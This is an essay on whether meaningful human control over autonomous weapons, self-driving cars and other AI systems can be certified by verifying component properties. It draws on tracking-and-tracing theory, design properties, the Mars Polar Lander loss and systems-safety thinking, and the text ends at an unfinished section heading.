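# Whether meaningful human control can be certified by verifying component properties

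## Human control as something to be certified

An autonomous system is under meaningful human control when it responds to human reasons and some person is properly responsible for what it does. The term comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention after launch. Researchers now also apply it to self-driving cars, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and the screening of job applicants. Meaningful human control is meant to prevent responsibility gaps, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes as situations in which no moral agent is responsible.

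A government that buys such a system, or a regulator that admits it to the market, would like to know beforehand whether people will really be in control of it. Assessors ordinarily settle questions like this about machines with a checklist. They check, for example, that the system has a working override and keeps a log, and that the operator has passed the training course. If every item passes, the system is certified. Specialists disagree about whether this procedure can establish meaningful human control or only shows that the items on the list are in order.

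### The phrase and the weapons talks

Liu and Xu (2025) note in *Human-controllable AI* that the phrase "meaningful human control" has no definite inventor, but they credit its introduction to Article 36, a British organization that works on the harm weapons cause. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) was a commentary on British policy, written just after a defence minister had assured Parliament that the operation of weapons systems would always be under human control. Article 36 welcomed the promise but considered it too weak, because someone always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, and that is clearly not enough control by itself. It asked instead for meaningful human control over individual attacks, with three requirements. First, operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, why an object has been suggested as a target, the aims of the mission and the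 weapon's effects. Second, a person must start the attack by a positive action. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

Certification was part of this argument from the start, because Article 36 was answering a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. The note held that it would be entirely legal to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, provided someone could show that the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the laws of war. It described the obstacles as technical: testing and certifying the software would be slow and very expensive, and judging proportionality would probably need some form of artificial intelligence. Article 36 thought this misread the law. The rule of proportionality forbids civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and nobody can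 say where harm becomes excessive. Applying the rule requires a person to make a moral judgement, so a tester has no fixed answer to check the software against.

In November 2013 the organization took the question to delegates of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty that has since been the main forum for UN talks on the subject. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) gives an example that later writers took up, in which a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information, is in the loop but does not exercise meaningful control. The memorandum also describes an existing weapon, the sensor-fused munition. A commander picks a target area, and the munition searches it and strikes the first object that matches its programmed parameters, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. A tractor, a lorry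 or a school bus may match too. Any control the commander has depends on how broad those parameters are, how large the area is, how long the search lasts and what she knows about who else is there. An assessor could test the sensor thoroughly on a firing range and still not know whether civilian vehicles use the target area.

*Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, points out that people had begun to leave the words "over individual attacks" off the phrase "meaningful human control", so that it could equally mean control over weapon systems or over their critical functions. Anyone who drafts a certificate has to settle first which kind of control it covers, because a commander may decide when to switch a weapon system on and have no say in any particular attack.

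The wording in the talks has also changed. The draft by a group of government experts, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) treats the old and new phrases as alternatives, on the ground that the characterization matters more than the term. A later draft broke the requirement down into specific measures, which a Red Cross working paper, ICRC (2026), singles out as practical operational guidance. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to the chair's account in the transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the report requires control and human judgement and specifies how people exercise them. That conference, in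 November, gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and left open whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. Weapons certifiers therefore currently have no binding international text on human control to certify against.

### Tracking and tracing

Much later work builds on the theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), which starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of ordinary moral responsibility, the theory of guidance control. In that account, a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism behind the decision responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic who sees that he ought to go out and help someone in the street, but cannot bring himself to do it, fails the first condition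 because his mechanism does not respond to reasons well enough. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons well, but through a mechanism that somebody else put there. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machine as part of the mechanism through which people decide and act, and apply both conditions to the combination.

Out of responsiveness they get tracking: the condition that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human moral reasons. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to the mercury in a thermometer, which rises and falls with the temperature and stays put when only the humidity changes. The definition is counterfactual, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take its form from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a commander relies on a system to find out whether children are present at a target. The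 system tracks that fact if two things are true:

- if children were present, the system would indicate that they were;
- if no children were present, the system would not indicate that they were.

Something similar has to hold for reasons. Had the commander's morally relevant reasons been different, the system would have behaved differently.

Tracking is harder to check than accuracy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recall an image classifier that separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake. It relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it did not track wolves and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. An assessor therefore has to infer from a sample of observed cases how a system would behave in cases that have not come up. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven nonetheless want a system to be responsive "demonstrably and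 verifiably", and they accept that in practice someone may need to set a threshold for sufficient reliability. Whose reasons count, and which ones, depends on the setting. A car has to comply with traffic law, for example, but people can have meaningful control over it even if it could never comply with the laws of war.

Tracing is the condition that one can follow the system's behaviour back to at least one person with a proper moral and technical understanding of it. That person may be a designer, a programmer, a commander or a user, and need not be present when things go wrong. An everyday example is the drunk driver, who cannot drive well at the moment of the crash but chose to drink earlier, knowing that he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the same person to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and also to understand that other people may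 legitimately blame her for those effects.

In their example of failure, the programmers of a weapon know exactly how limited it is but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume the commanders will take responsibility. The commanders do, but they overestimate the weapon. An assessor who checked separately for technical understanding and acceptance of responsibility would find each of them, but tracing fails because no one person has both.

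Tracking and tracing are conditions on a human-AI system, meaning the machine together with the people who design, operate and supervise it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four properties of such systems that are more concrete, for engineers to work with. A system can satisfy tracking and tracing without being good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can meet both conditions, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this because the attack is deliberate and she is to blame for it. A certificate of meaningful human control would therefore not certify lawfulness.

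### Verification, validation and certification

Verification means checking that something meets its specification, while validation means checking that it also does what people need in its real setting. Suppose a factory robot arm has a stop button that should cut the power within a fifth of a second of a press. An engineer presses the button a thousand times, and the power goes off fast enough each time, so she has verified the button. On the factory floor, however, the button is on a cabinet four metres from where the operator works, and a malfunctioning arm can hit a colleague within a second, before anyone reaches the button. Validation would have shown that the button does not let anyone stop the arm in time, even though it works as specified.

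Certification is a formal statement by an authorized body that something meets stated requirements, so what a certificate shows depends on how those requirements are worded. The robot arm meets a requirement for a stop button that cuts the power within a fifth of a second, but certifying this does not make the colleague any safer. If the requirement is instead that a person can stop the arm before it hurts anyone, the thousand button presses are only a small part of the evidence, and the assessor also has to examine the floor plan, the staffing and the speed of the arm. For high-risk AI systems, the EU AI Act prescribes a conformity assessment, the legal procedure for showing that a product meets the requirements for entering the market.

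### A car that hands over to its driver

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a less tidy case than the button, a car that steers itself but sometimes requires its driver to take over. Under normal circumstances it completes a whole trip alone, which the manufacturer emphasizes in its marketing. The driver may take her hands off the wheel but must supervise constantly and take over when alerted. The car alerts her with a visual warning and a loud signal, but it does not monitor her state.

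Five things have to happen for that handover to work. The table pairs each with a check an assessor could make on one component and something that check would not settle.

| Step | A check on one part | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The warning sounds | Trigger the alert on a test bench and measure it | Whether the car detects that it needs help |
| The driver notices | Test her hearing and eyesight | Whether she notices after an hour in which nothing happened |
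| She understands | Examine her on the manual | Whether she can tell what the car has missed on this road |
| She has authority to act | Confirm that turning the wheel overrides the automation | Whether she takes it to be her place to overrule the car |
| She has time to act | Measure the interval the car allows after a warning | Whether noticing and understanding have used it up |

The chance of a successful handover is a product of five probabilities,

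$$P(\text{handover}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5,$$

where each $p_i$ is the probability that a step succeeds given that all the steps before it have succeeded. With 0.95 for every step (a made-up figure) the product is about 0.77, and to get 0.95 for the whole handover each step would need about 0.99. The word "given" matters more than the arithmetic. An eye test measures how well a driver sees when she is sitting in front of a chart and expecting letters, which is not the probability that belongs in the formula.

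### Two kinds of component, three inferences

A claim to have verified the components of human control may refer to part properties or to constituent conditions. Part properties are features of one part of the human-AI system that an assessor can check on that part alone, such as whether an alert works or whether a driver has passed a course. Everything in the table's middle column is of this kind. Constituent conditions are those into which a theory breaks down meaningful human control, such as tracking and tracing. They hold or fail of the car, its driver and its makers together, so an assessor can't verify them by examining the alert alone. "Component property" covers both, and lists of requirements tend to mix them. In Article 36's 2013 list, an assessor could check much of the requirement for a positive action by examining the firing mechanism, but whether an operator has adequate information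 depends on the combination of the display, the operator, the target area and the time available.

A certifier who begins with checks on parts and ends with a statement about meaningful human control has to make three inferences.

- From part properties to constituent conditions. The alert works, the driver has passed her course and the log records everything. The certifier concludes that car and driver together respond to the relevant reasons, and that some person both understands the car and answers for it. But the engineers may know what the car cannot do and regard the driver as responsible, while the driver has believed the advertisements. That is the programmers and the commanders over again.
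- From constituent conditions to meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present tracking and tracing as necessary conditions. An assessor who had somehow established both would still need an argument that nothing else is missing.
- From control at approval to control in later use. The certifier's evidence dates from before the car went on sale. Afterwards the manufacturer changes the software, the driver gets used to months without a warning, and eventually she sells the car to somebody who never reads the manual.

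How much a certificate can guarantee depends partly on how one understands control. Liu and Xu describe meaningful human control as "a set of operational and implementable core elements", which suggests a property that an assessor could check. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disaster response, warns that audit trails and compliance checklists may demonstrate control only on paper. This warning fits the opposite view, that people and organizations achieve or fail to achieve control while using a system.

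## Conceptual analysis: necessary and sufficient conditions

Tracking and tracing specify what an engineer should achieve, but not what to build. In a 2021 preprint, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to fill this gap with four properties of human-AI systems that designers can work towards and assessors can look for. The 2023 journal version keeps the same four.

The group included engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers. They took meaningful human control as the goal, with tracking and tracing as the principle behind it. They brainstormed solutions that might bring about such control and sorted their ideas into themes. A solution found this way can help bring about control without being necessary for it, just as exercise helps people live long, though some live long without it.

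### The four properties and the car

Car makers already describe an operational design domain, the roads, weather and traffic in which the automation can do its job. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add a moral operational design domain, which contains only what a system both can and ought to do. A hammer, for example, can serve as a weapon but ought not to. For the car that hands over to its driver, the relevant reasons include safety, short journeys and freedom for older people, and these may conflict. If the quickest route runs past a primary school just as the children come out, the car may be able to drive there, but the parents as well as the owner have a stake in whether it should. Somebody has to write this domain down, and the system then has to stay inside it. Engineers can enforce physical limits with methods such as geofencing, which keeps a vehicle out of mapped areas. Moral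 limits are harder to enforce. Engineers could set probabilistic guarantees on outcomes, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that these might not hold in the real world.

The driver and the car also need appropriate and compatible representations of the task, of each other's limits and of who is doing what. A representation may be the driver's mental model or the software's model of her. A mismatch is dangerous when the driver believes that the automation has control while the software treats her as having it. The handover car's design comes close to creating this mismatch, given how its maker advertises the car. Designers also have to decide how much information about other people the car should represent. A pedestrian's position and path may be enough, or the car may also need to represent her age and intentions.

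The next property concerns the match between what people can do, what they may do and what they answer for. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take it from work by Flemisch and co-authors on human-machine systems:

$$\text{ability} \geq \text{authority} \geq \text{responsibility}.$$

People should have authority only over what they are able to do, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. (One sentence in the preprint reverses authority and ability, apparently by mistake.) The driver has plenty of authority, since she can steer, brake or take over whenever she likes. But if the car alerts her only at the last second, or if months of idle supervision have dulled her skills, she has less ability than authority, and holding her responsible makes her a scapegoat. The paper's other example is software that scores job applicants from video interviews. A manager makes the final hiring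 decision, but this authority means little if she just approves the software's recommendations.

Finally, explicit links should run in both directions between the machine's actions and people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Suppose a manager at the manufacturer decides to leave out a camera that would monitor the driver's eyes. The forward link requires her to realize, when she decides, that she will share responsibility for drivers who doze off. The backward link requires an investigator examining a crash years later to be able to find that decision and the person who made it. The manufacturer therefore has to log design and policy decisions as well as driving data. This is difficult when many people and devices have contributed to one outcome.

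All four are constituent conditions, although each is closely related to part properties. An engineer can test a crash recorder on a bench, but an investigator's ability to trace the recording to the manager depends on the manufacturer's archive, staff and willingness to cooperate.

### What a necessary condition lets an assessor say

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues do not consider the four properties sufficient for meaningful human control, but "deem them necessary from a design perspective". A system developed to have all four may still not be fully under meaningful human control, whereas one that completely lacks any of them is not under such control. Each property is a matter of degree and has several dimensions. Determining how much of each is enough in a given context would generally require "a thorough qualitative and situated analysis".

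If $M$ stands for meaningful human control and $P_1$ to $P_4$ for the properties, the necessity claim is

$$M \Rightarrow (P_1 \land P_2 \land P_3 \land P_4).$$

An assessor who finds that one of the necessary properties is missing can conclude that control is missing too, and refuse the certificate. But finding all of the properties does not establish control, just as a full fuel tank does not establish that an engine will run. Since a certificate asserts that control is present, a list of necessary conditions is better suited to refusing certificates than to granting them.

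It isn't very well suited to refusing them either, at least as the claim stands. The properties rule out control only where one is *completely* missing, and the handover car does not completely lack any of them. Its maker has some idea of where it should drive, the driver knows roughly what it does, the steering wheel works and the company keeps some records. An assessor who wants to turn the car down because the driver gets too little warning needs a stronger premise than the paper offers. If $d_i$ is the degree to which the car has property $i$, and $t_i(c)$ is the degree that context $c$ demands, the paper supports

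$$d_i = 0 \Rightarrow \neg M,$$

but a refusal in practice will nearly always rest on

$$d_i < t_i(c) \Rightarrow \neg M.$$

The paper does not give values for $t_i(c)$, and writing $d_i$ as a single number is a simplification. One car might give its driver a long warning that is hard to interpret, and another a short warning that is immediately clear. Someone would have to decide how to weigh time against clarity before the two cars' scores could be compared.

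Authorities sometimes set sharp thresholds for things that vary by degree. Alcohol impairs driving gradually, but legislators could set a legal limit using a single measurable quantity, blood alcohol concentration, and data from many crashes. Nobody has a comparable unit for how well a driver's understanding of her car agrees with the software's model of her.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues reject a pass-or-fail reading most directly for the moral domain. They write that assessing whether an AI agent stays within this domain is "not a binary check". People disagree about moral limits, many of the relevant considerations are hard to measure, and a person must be free to decide that the system should leave its domain. A driver who crosses a solid white line to let an ambulance through does the right thing by taking the car outside its written domain, but her action would fail a binary check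 for staying within it.

They also hold that improving a system on any of the properties improves tracking or tracing, and so increases control. This is plausible if nothing else changes, but one improvement can undo another. Suppose the manufacturer strengthens the forward link by having the car remind the driver every ten minutes that she is responsible. She may soon stop reading messages, including the warning that the camera is dirty.

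Suryana's (2026) Delft dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, treats control as a principle to guide design, not as an end-state. One proposition he offered for debate at his defence is that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control". A certificate could avoid this problem by claiming only enough control for a stated use. The assessor would then need to justify what counts as enough, and she could not do that from the list of properties.

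### What would make a list sufficient

Adding tracking and tracing themselves would strengthen the list, since the four properties are meant to support them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven come close to treating these two conditions as sufficient in the case of the commander who knowingly orders an unlawful attack, since they say her weapon may still be under meaningful human control.

As worded, the tracing condition does not require that the person who understands the system can still act on it. For example, an automatic sluice gate might respond very well to the risk of flooding. The engineer who designed it understood it completely and accepted responsibility for it, but she has since retired, and nobody now at the water board can change its settings or stop it. The gate responds to the right reasons and its behaviour traces back to her, but it would be odd to say that people are in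 control of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would probably agree, because they add elsewhere that tracing requires people along the chain who are able and motivated to take active steps against bad outcomes. That is a further condition, close to the match between ability and responsibility, and a critic could still look for counterexamples to the longer list.

A short list of conditions can be jointly sufficient, as "unmarried" and "man" are for "bachelor". A theorist could likewise define meaningful human control by five or six conditions on the whole human-AI system, which would make them sufficient by definition. But verifying those conditions would be about as hard as verifying control itself, so the definition would help an assessor little.

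Lists of component properties have the opposite fault. The assessor can check every item, but for any such list we can describe a car that passes every check and still isn't under meaningful human control, for a reason the list omits. For example, the driver may have taken medication that makes her drowsy, or the rental company may have left the display in a language she can't read. The assessor can add items about medication and language, but the next counterexample will concern something else. Adding "and nothing else interferes" would close the list, but there is no test for that item. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that designers and regulators cannot account for every interaction in advance, and therefore speak of "designing for emergence".

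This argument weakens as the environment becomes more restricted. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that people could have meaningful control over a car that cannot safely interact with cyclists if it drives in a separate lane without cyclists. A shuttle on a fenced track between two airport terminals meets so few kinds of situation that a finite list might come close to covering them. The certificate would then depend on the fence, so inspectors would have to check the fence too.

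### Whether the properties are really necessary

A case in which people are in control although a property is missing would refute the claim that the properties are necessary. The explicit links are the best place to look for such a case, because Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that the links might be "a more demanding form of tracing" than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven originally proposed.

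Suppose two sisters run an orchard with a driverless tractor that they built and programmed together. Both know it cannot detect a person lying in the grass, so they clear and lock the orchard before they start it. Both accept that the neighbours will blame them if it hurts someone. They have never written down where the tractor may drive, and they keep no log because they agree on changes over breakfast. One afternoon it goes through a neighbour's fence, and they can't work out which of them had set the turning distance or when.

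On the original definition, either sister is enough for the tractor to meet the tracing condition, since each has the technical and the moral understanding. But the tractor has no explicit backward link, so the necessity claim implies that it is not under meaningful human control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would accept that result. They write that tracing would be lost without a readily identifiable link, even if everyone involved decided responsibly and with full awareness. They require explicit links because these make the tracing condition inspectable. That is a reason to think that without such links an outsider cannot find out whether tracing holds, but it could still hold.

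Veluwenkamp (2022) distinguishes the worry about whether the appropriate person is responsible when an autonomous system causes harm from the worry about whether anyone knows who that person is. In the orchard someone is responsible, but neither the neighbour nor the sisters can say whose decision it was. Veluwenkamp holds that an account of meaningful human control must address both worries if it is to answer the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued that the ethics of war requires someone whom we can justly hold responsible for each death. On that view the tractor does fall short of meaningful human control, but only slightly, because the sisters can accept responsibility together, which a company with four thousand engineers and high staff turnover can't do.

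Whether the tractor is a counterexample to the necessity claim therefore depends on whether control has to be visible to other people. A certifier needs explicit links and a written domain to certify control, even in cases where people can have control without them. An inspector at the orchard would find nothing to inspect and could reasonably refuse a certificate, but she should record that the sisters had not demonstrated control, not that they lacked it. "Necessary from a design perspective" may mean roughly that anyone who sets out to build a large system under meaningful human control should include these properties.

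Control is harder to have without the other two properties. If a driver badly misunderstands her car and has no time to intervene, then any control must lie with somebody else, who will need to understand the car correctly and be able to act on that understanding.

### Tracking and what would have happened

An assessor might test for tracking directly instead of using the lists. Because tracking is counterfactual, it resembles an ordinary disposition. Sugar in a jar is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water, because of properties it has now. Fischer and Ravizza regard responsiveness to reasons in the same way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain that the theory uses other possible scenarios only to reveal a disposition that the actual mechanism has.

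A car that has learned to stop for the paint at crossings, rather than for pedestrians, can still pass tests of whether it stops for pedestrians. Its testers place a dummy pedestrian on a painted crossing a thousand times, and the car stops every time. They also confirm that it does not stop needlessly on an empty stretch of road.

| Situation | A car that responds to people | A car that responds to paint |
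|---|---|---|
| Person on a painted crossing | Stops | Stops |
| Empty road, no crossing | Drives on | Drives on |
| Empty painted crossing | Drives on | Stops |
| Person crossing elsewhere | Stops | Drives on |

The testers have covered the top two rows, where the cars behave identically. If a car fails each trial with probability $p$, its chance of passing $n$ independent trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives $p \approx 3/n$, so after a thousand faultless stops the testers can say with 95% confidence that the car fails in fewer than about three cases in a thousand. This bound holds only for cases drawn from the same population as the tests, so the testers can't apply it to a child who runs out between two parked cars.

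Good testers would include the bottom two rows and catch this car at once. They might still pass another car that responds to upright moving shapes and misses a man in a wheelchair. Each new kind of test rules out one more wrong explanation of a car's good behaviour, so testers can become very confident that it responds to people. The support is still inductive, because there is no limit to the number of possible wrong explanations. Examining the mechanism also helps if engineers can show which signals the braking depends on, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues note that even the programmer sometimes cannot do this with learned software.

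The parent theory is not much help with the separate question of how responsive the car has to be. In Veluwenkamp's summary, Fischer and Ravizza require a mechanism that leads the agent to recognize the relevant reasons in many circumstances and to act on some of them in some circumstances. That standard is sensible for blame, since a shoplifter who would have put the bottle back if he had seen a guard is responsive enough to be held responsible for the theft. But it is too weak for a car, which would be dangerous if it stopped for pedestrians only in some circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect the required responsiveness to vary with the setting, so that a robot in healthcare should respond more to a user's signs of distress than one in a shop.

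Tracking also depends on who is using the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a cockpit gauge that always shows 10% more fuel than there is. The old crew know about the error and correct for it, so for them the gauge tracks the fuel level. It doesn't do so for a new crew who haven't been told about the error. A technician who examines the gauge would get the same readings whichever crew was flying, and would have to talk to the crew to discover the difference.

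The surroundings can also make up for a defect. If railings run along the whole street so that people can cross only at painted crossings, the car that responds to paint will stop for everyone who crosses, though it will also stop at many empty crossings. As long as the railings stay in place, the car and street together respond to the reason for stopping much better than the car does alone.

All these tests concern tracking. Tracing depends on what people understand and accept, which their behaviour may not show. Suryana found in driving-simulator experiments that behavioural data can capture aspects of tracking in particular interactions, but that one can't infer tracing from behaviour alone.

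### Different theories, different verdicts

An assessor's list comes from a theory of control, and the available theories disagree in ways that would change the result. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reviewed work on weapons, automated driving and healthcare to extract principles suited to any autonomous system. He describes tracing as the presence of one or more people who can exert control over the system and bear moral responsibility for what it does. He describes tracking as the system's ability to act responsibly and adhere to human reasons and intentions. These definitions change the original wording only slightly, but the sluice gate, which meets the original tracing condition because of its retired designer, fails Calvert's version because nobody can exert control over it now.

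Calvert also builds on a proximity scale, which orders reasons by how close they are to the action. When a car steers right, the most proximal reason may be the driver's intention to leave the motorway. Her plan to get home and her wish to be fresh for work are more distal, and the norms of society are at the distal end. A system can track reasons well at one end of the scale and badly at the other. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, a philosophical account from 2026, describes "impeccable" proximal tracking that coexists with a failure of distal tracking. For example, a car might obey its driver's instruction at every junction to avoid motorways, and so get her to the hospital too late.

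To evaluate tracing, Calvert and his co-authors developed a cascade model. The assessor identifies the components of the driving system, including the driver, the vehicle and the traffic environment, then scores how far each person involved is able to exert meaningful control. This method deals with degrees more openly than a checklist does, and it requires the assessor to look beyond the driver. But the score depends on the rule for combining the parts. Suppose a driver gets 0.9 for understanding, 0.9 for authority and 0.2 for the time she has to react (invented numbers). The average is about 0.67, while the minimum is 0.2. If control requires all three, as the rule about ability and responsibility suggests, the minimum is the better guide. A certificate that gave only the final score would not show which rule the assessor had used.

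Accounts also differ over which people to include. Calvert remarks that Kwik's (2022) framework for autonomous weapons concentrates on the operator and leaves out other people who influence the weapon. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a simulator study, likewise considers only the driver. Neither approach would cover the manager who left out the camera.

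Veluwenkamp has a more basic objection, about the kind of reason that a system has to track. A motivating reason is the one for which somebody acts, usually a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. The two differ when people make mistakes. Someone who wrongly believes that it will rain has a motivating reason to take an umbrella, but no normative reason. Veluwenkamp thinks a 2018 paper by Calvert and co-authors is mistaken to use "reasons" for anything that can motivate and explain behaviour, such as intentions and plans. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, drug addicts are not in control because they fail to respond to the good reasons they have for stopping, even though they do respond to their own desires. If meaningful human control gets its credibility from theories of this kind, it has to concern normative reasons as well.

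Suppose a driver wants to overtake and believes the road is clear, but a cyclist is just beyond the bend. A car that tracks her motivating reasons pulls out, while one that tracks normative reasons stays behind. An assessor who follows the 2018 definition would ask drivers what they intended and compare their answers with what the car did. One who follows Veluwenkamp would compare the car's behaviour with the facts on the road, and would have to judge what those facts give people reason to do. The car that stays behind might fail the first assessment and pass the second.

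The choice also affects who counts as responsible. The 2018 paper held that drivers are fully responsible for what the vehicle does to the extent that it responds to their intentions. Veluwenkamp replies that tracking cannot pick out a responsible person if all normative reasons are agent-neutral, as classical utilitarians believe, meaning that a reason for one person is equally a reason for anyone else in the same circumstances. If a cyclist ahead gives the driver, the designer and the regulator the same reason to want the car to slow down, then the car's slowing down does not show which of them is in control. Veluwenkamp's preferred solution is to give up the idea that tracking assigns responsibility and to use tracing for that instead. A certifier could then test whether a car tracks reasons without deciding whose they are, but could no longer conclude that the driver is responsible because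 the car responds to the driver's intentions.

Even if tracking is understood in terms of normative reasons, some tests may have no correct answer. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) describes cases where the relevant reasons don't settle what to do, and argues that these are a problem for both tracking and tracing. If safety favours one route, an elderly passenger's independence favours another, and neither consideration outweighs the other, an assessor can't mark the car wrong for taking either route.

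The two readings of tracking differ most sharply in the case of the commander's unlawful attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that her indiscriminate weapon satisfies tracking because it responds to her reasons, even though those reasons are wrong. If only normative reasons count, it is hard to see how the weapon could satisfy tracking, since the facts gave nobody a good reason for the attack. Two assessors using different readings could therefore agree on every fact about the weapon and its commander but disagree about whether it is under meaningful human control.

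## Systems theory: whether verified parts make a controlled whole

Under any theory of control, an assessor can examine mostly individual parts of a human-AI system, but her certificate covers the whole system. Safety engineers know this problem well. Nancy Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that making components reliable does not make a system safe. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the lesson: "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety."

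Reliable parts aren't necessary for safety. A railway signal's lamp may burn out every month, but if train drivers must treat a dark signal as red, the trains stop and nobody gets hurt. Reliability also isn't sufficient, because parts that work can still cause an accident together. Leveson told the magazine Control that such accidents are becoming more common as software and tighter coupling make the interactions between components more complex. She calls safety an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how the parts of a system interact and, like a traffic jam, can't be found by examining each part alone.

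### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and was never heard from again. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect the ground, and a touchdown signal shut down the descent engines. The legs unfolded while the lander was still on its parachute, and the movement could produce a brief false signal, which the software recorded as a touchdown if it lasted for two consecutive readings. The software began to act on that record 40 metres above the surface and would have switched off the engines at once. Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, gives the speed of impact as 22 metres per second.

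This is a reconstruction, because there are no flight data from the landing. The project had left out the telemetry for it to save money. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board at the laboratory that managed the mission, expresses little doubt about the probable cause but lists six other plausible ones.

In the board's reconstruction, the legs, sensors and engines met their specifications: the legs unfolded, the sensors gave a false signal that engineers knew unfolding would cause, and the engines stopped on command. People often say that every part met its specification, but whether the software did depends on what its specification was. Thomas Young, chairman of an independent review, told Congress in *Testimony of Thomas Young* that no requirement existed for the software to clear spurious signals before using the sensors. NASA's *Probable Scenario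 for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss* (2001) likewise finds that neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for verifying immunity to such signals. But Dr. Dobb's reports that there was a requirement to ignore them, which did not describe them, so the designers failed to account for them properly. JPL's board refers only to a software error. So the lander could be lost without any component breaking: either the software met its written requirements and still destroyed the lander, or it violated a requirement too vague to test against.

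Checking the software against its specification could not have revealed that the specification was wrong, even if that error counts as a defect in the software. The specification omitted what the legs do to the sensors, and only someone who considered the legs, the sensors and the software together had a reason to include it.

After NASA lost a sister spacecraft that September, more than fifty senior JPL experts did consider them together. They worked through the ways the landing could fail, including a premature touchdown signal. The contractor described how it had designed and tested the software, and the experts were left with no concerns. Their final report is dated 1 December, two days before the landing.

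A test of the whole sequence would probably have shown the fault. Young explains that the engineers ran a system test with wrongly wired sensors, so the false signals did not show up. They corrected the wiring but never repeated the full test of leg deployment. JPL's board later advised engineers to "test as you fly, and fly as you test". It rated the tests of leg deployment and of the descent engines as adequate, and the test of touchdown sensing as inadequate.

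### From spacecraft to AI

Dobbe, who works at Delft, applies Leveson's lessons to AI. He treats the software, its users and the institutions around it as one system, and holds that safety and other values emerge from all three. In his example of predictive policing, developers adjust a model until its outputs meet a fairness measure. Officers can still use their discretion to make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already police too heavily, and those arrests become training data for the next model.

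Leveson's definition of system safety, which *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) quotes, is the management of hazards. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under bad enough conditions. Engineers using this approach first decide which states the system must never enter, and then work out what that requires of each part and each interaction. Where a person or a machine has to keep the system out of those states, Dobbe lists four conditions on this controller. For the driver of the handover car they would come to something like this:

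- Goal: she knows what she has to prevent.
- Action: she can change what the car does.
- Observability: she can find out what the car and the traffic are doing.
- Model: she understands how the road and the automation will behave.

A checklist that requires a working override covers only the action condition. Even when the override works perfectly, a driver with the wrong model may turn the wheel the wrong way, do nothing, act at the wrong moment or let go too soon.

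Dobbe applies the conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities used a risk classification system and falsely accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. As he describes it, the system had plenty of influence over what happened to families, but it relied on illegitimate inputs, contained no model of what an accusation does to a household and had no safeguards. He believes analysts would have identified the hazards if they had included the families in their model. He may be right, but he already knew the outcome when he applied the conditions, so his analysis does not show that an analyst would have chosen the right model beforehand.

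Leveson's method is also harder to apply to control than to safety. It begins with a defined loss, such as a death, and people can usually agree on whether someone has died. A loss of meaningful human control may leave no trace, because a car can still get home safely while its driver sleeps. An engineer could define the loss as an injury that no person had both the understanding and the power to prevent. One hazard would then be the car travelling at motorway speed with a driver who could not take over in time. Designers can work with that, but they need a theory of control to justify defining the loss this way.

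Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call for "designing for emergence", which means shaping the social, physical and technical infrastructure so that desirable behaviour tends to emerge. They still expect a basic set of properties to be useful to regulators. For the handover car, designing for emergence might mean changing what dealers tell buyers, how roads are marked and how drivers report near misses. Favourable conditions make control more likely but do not guarantee it. For example, an assessor can check that dealers have stopped calling the car self-driving, but buyers may still treat it as self-driving.

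### Two strengths of emergence

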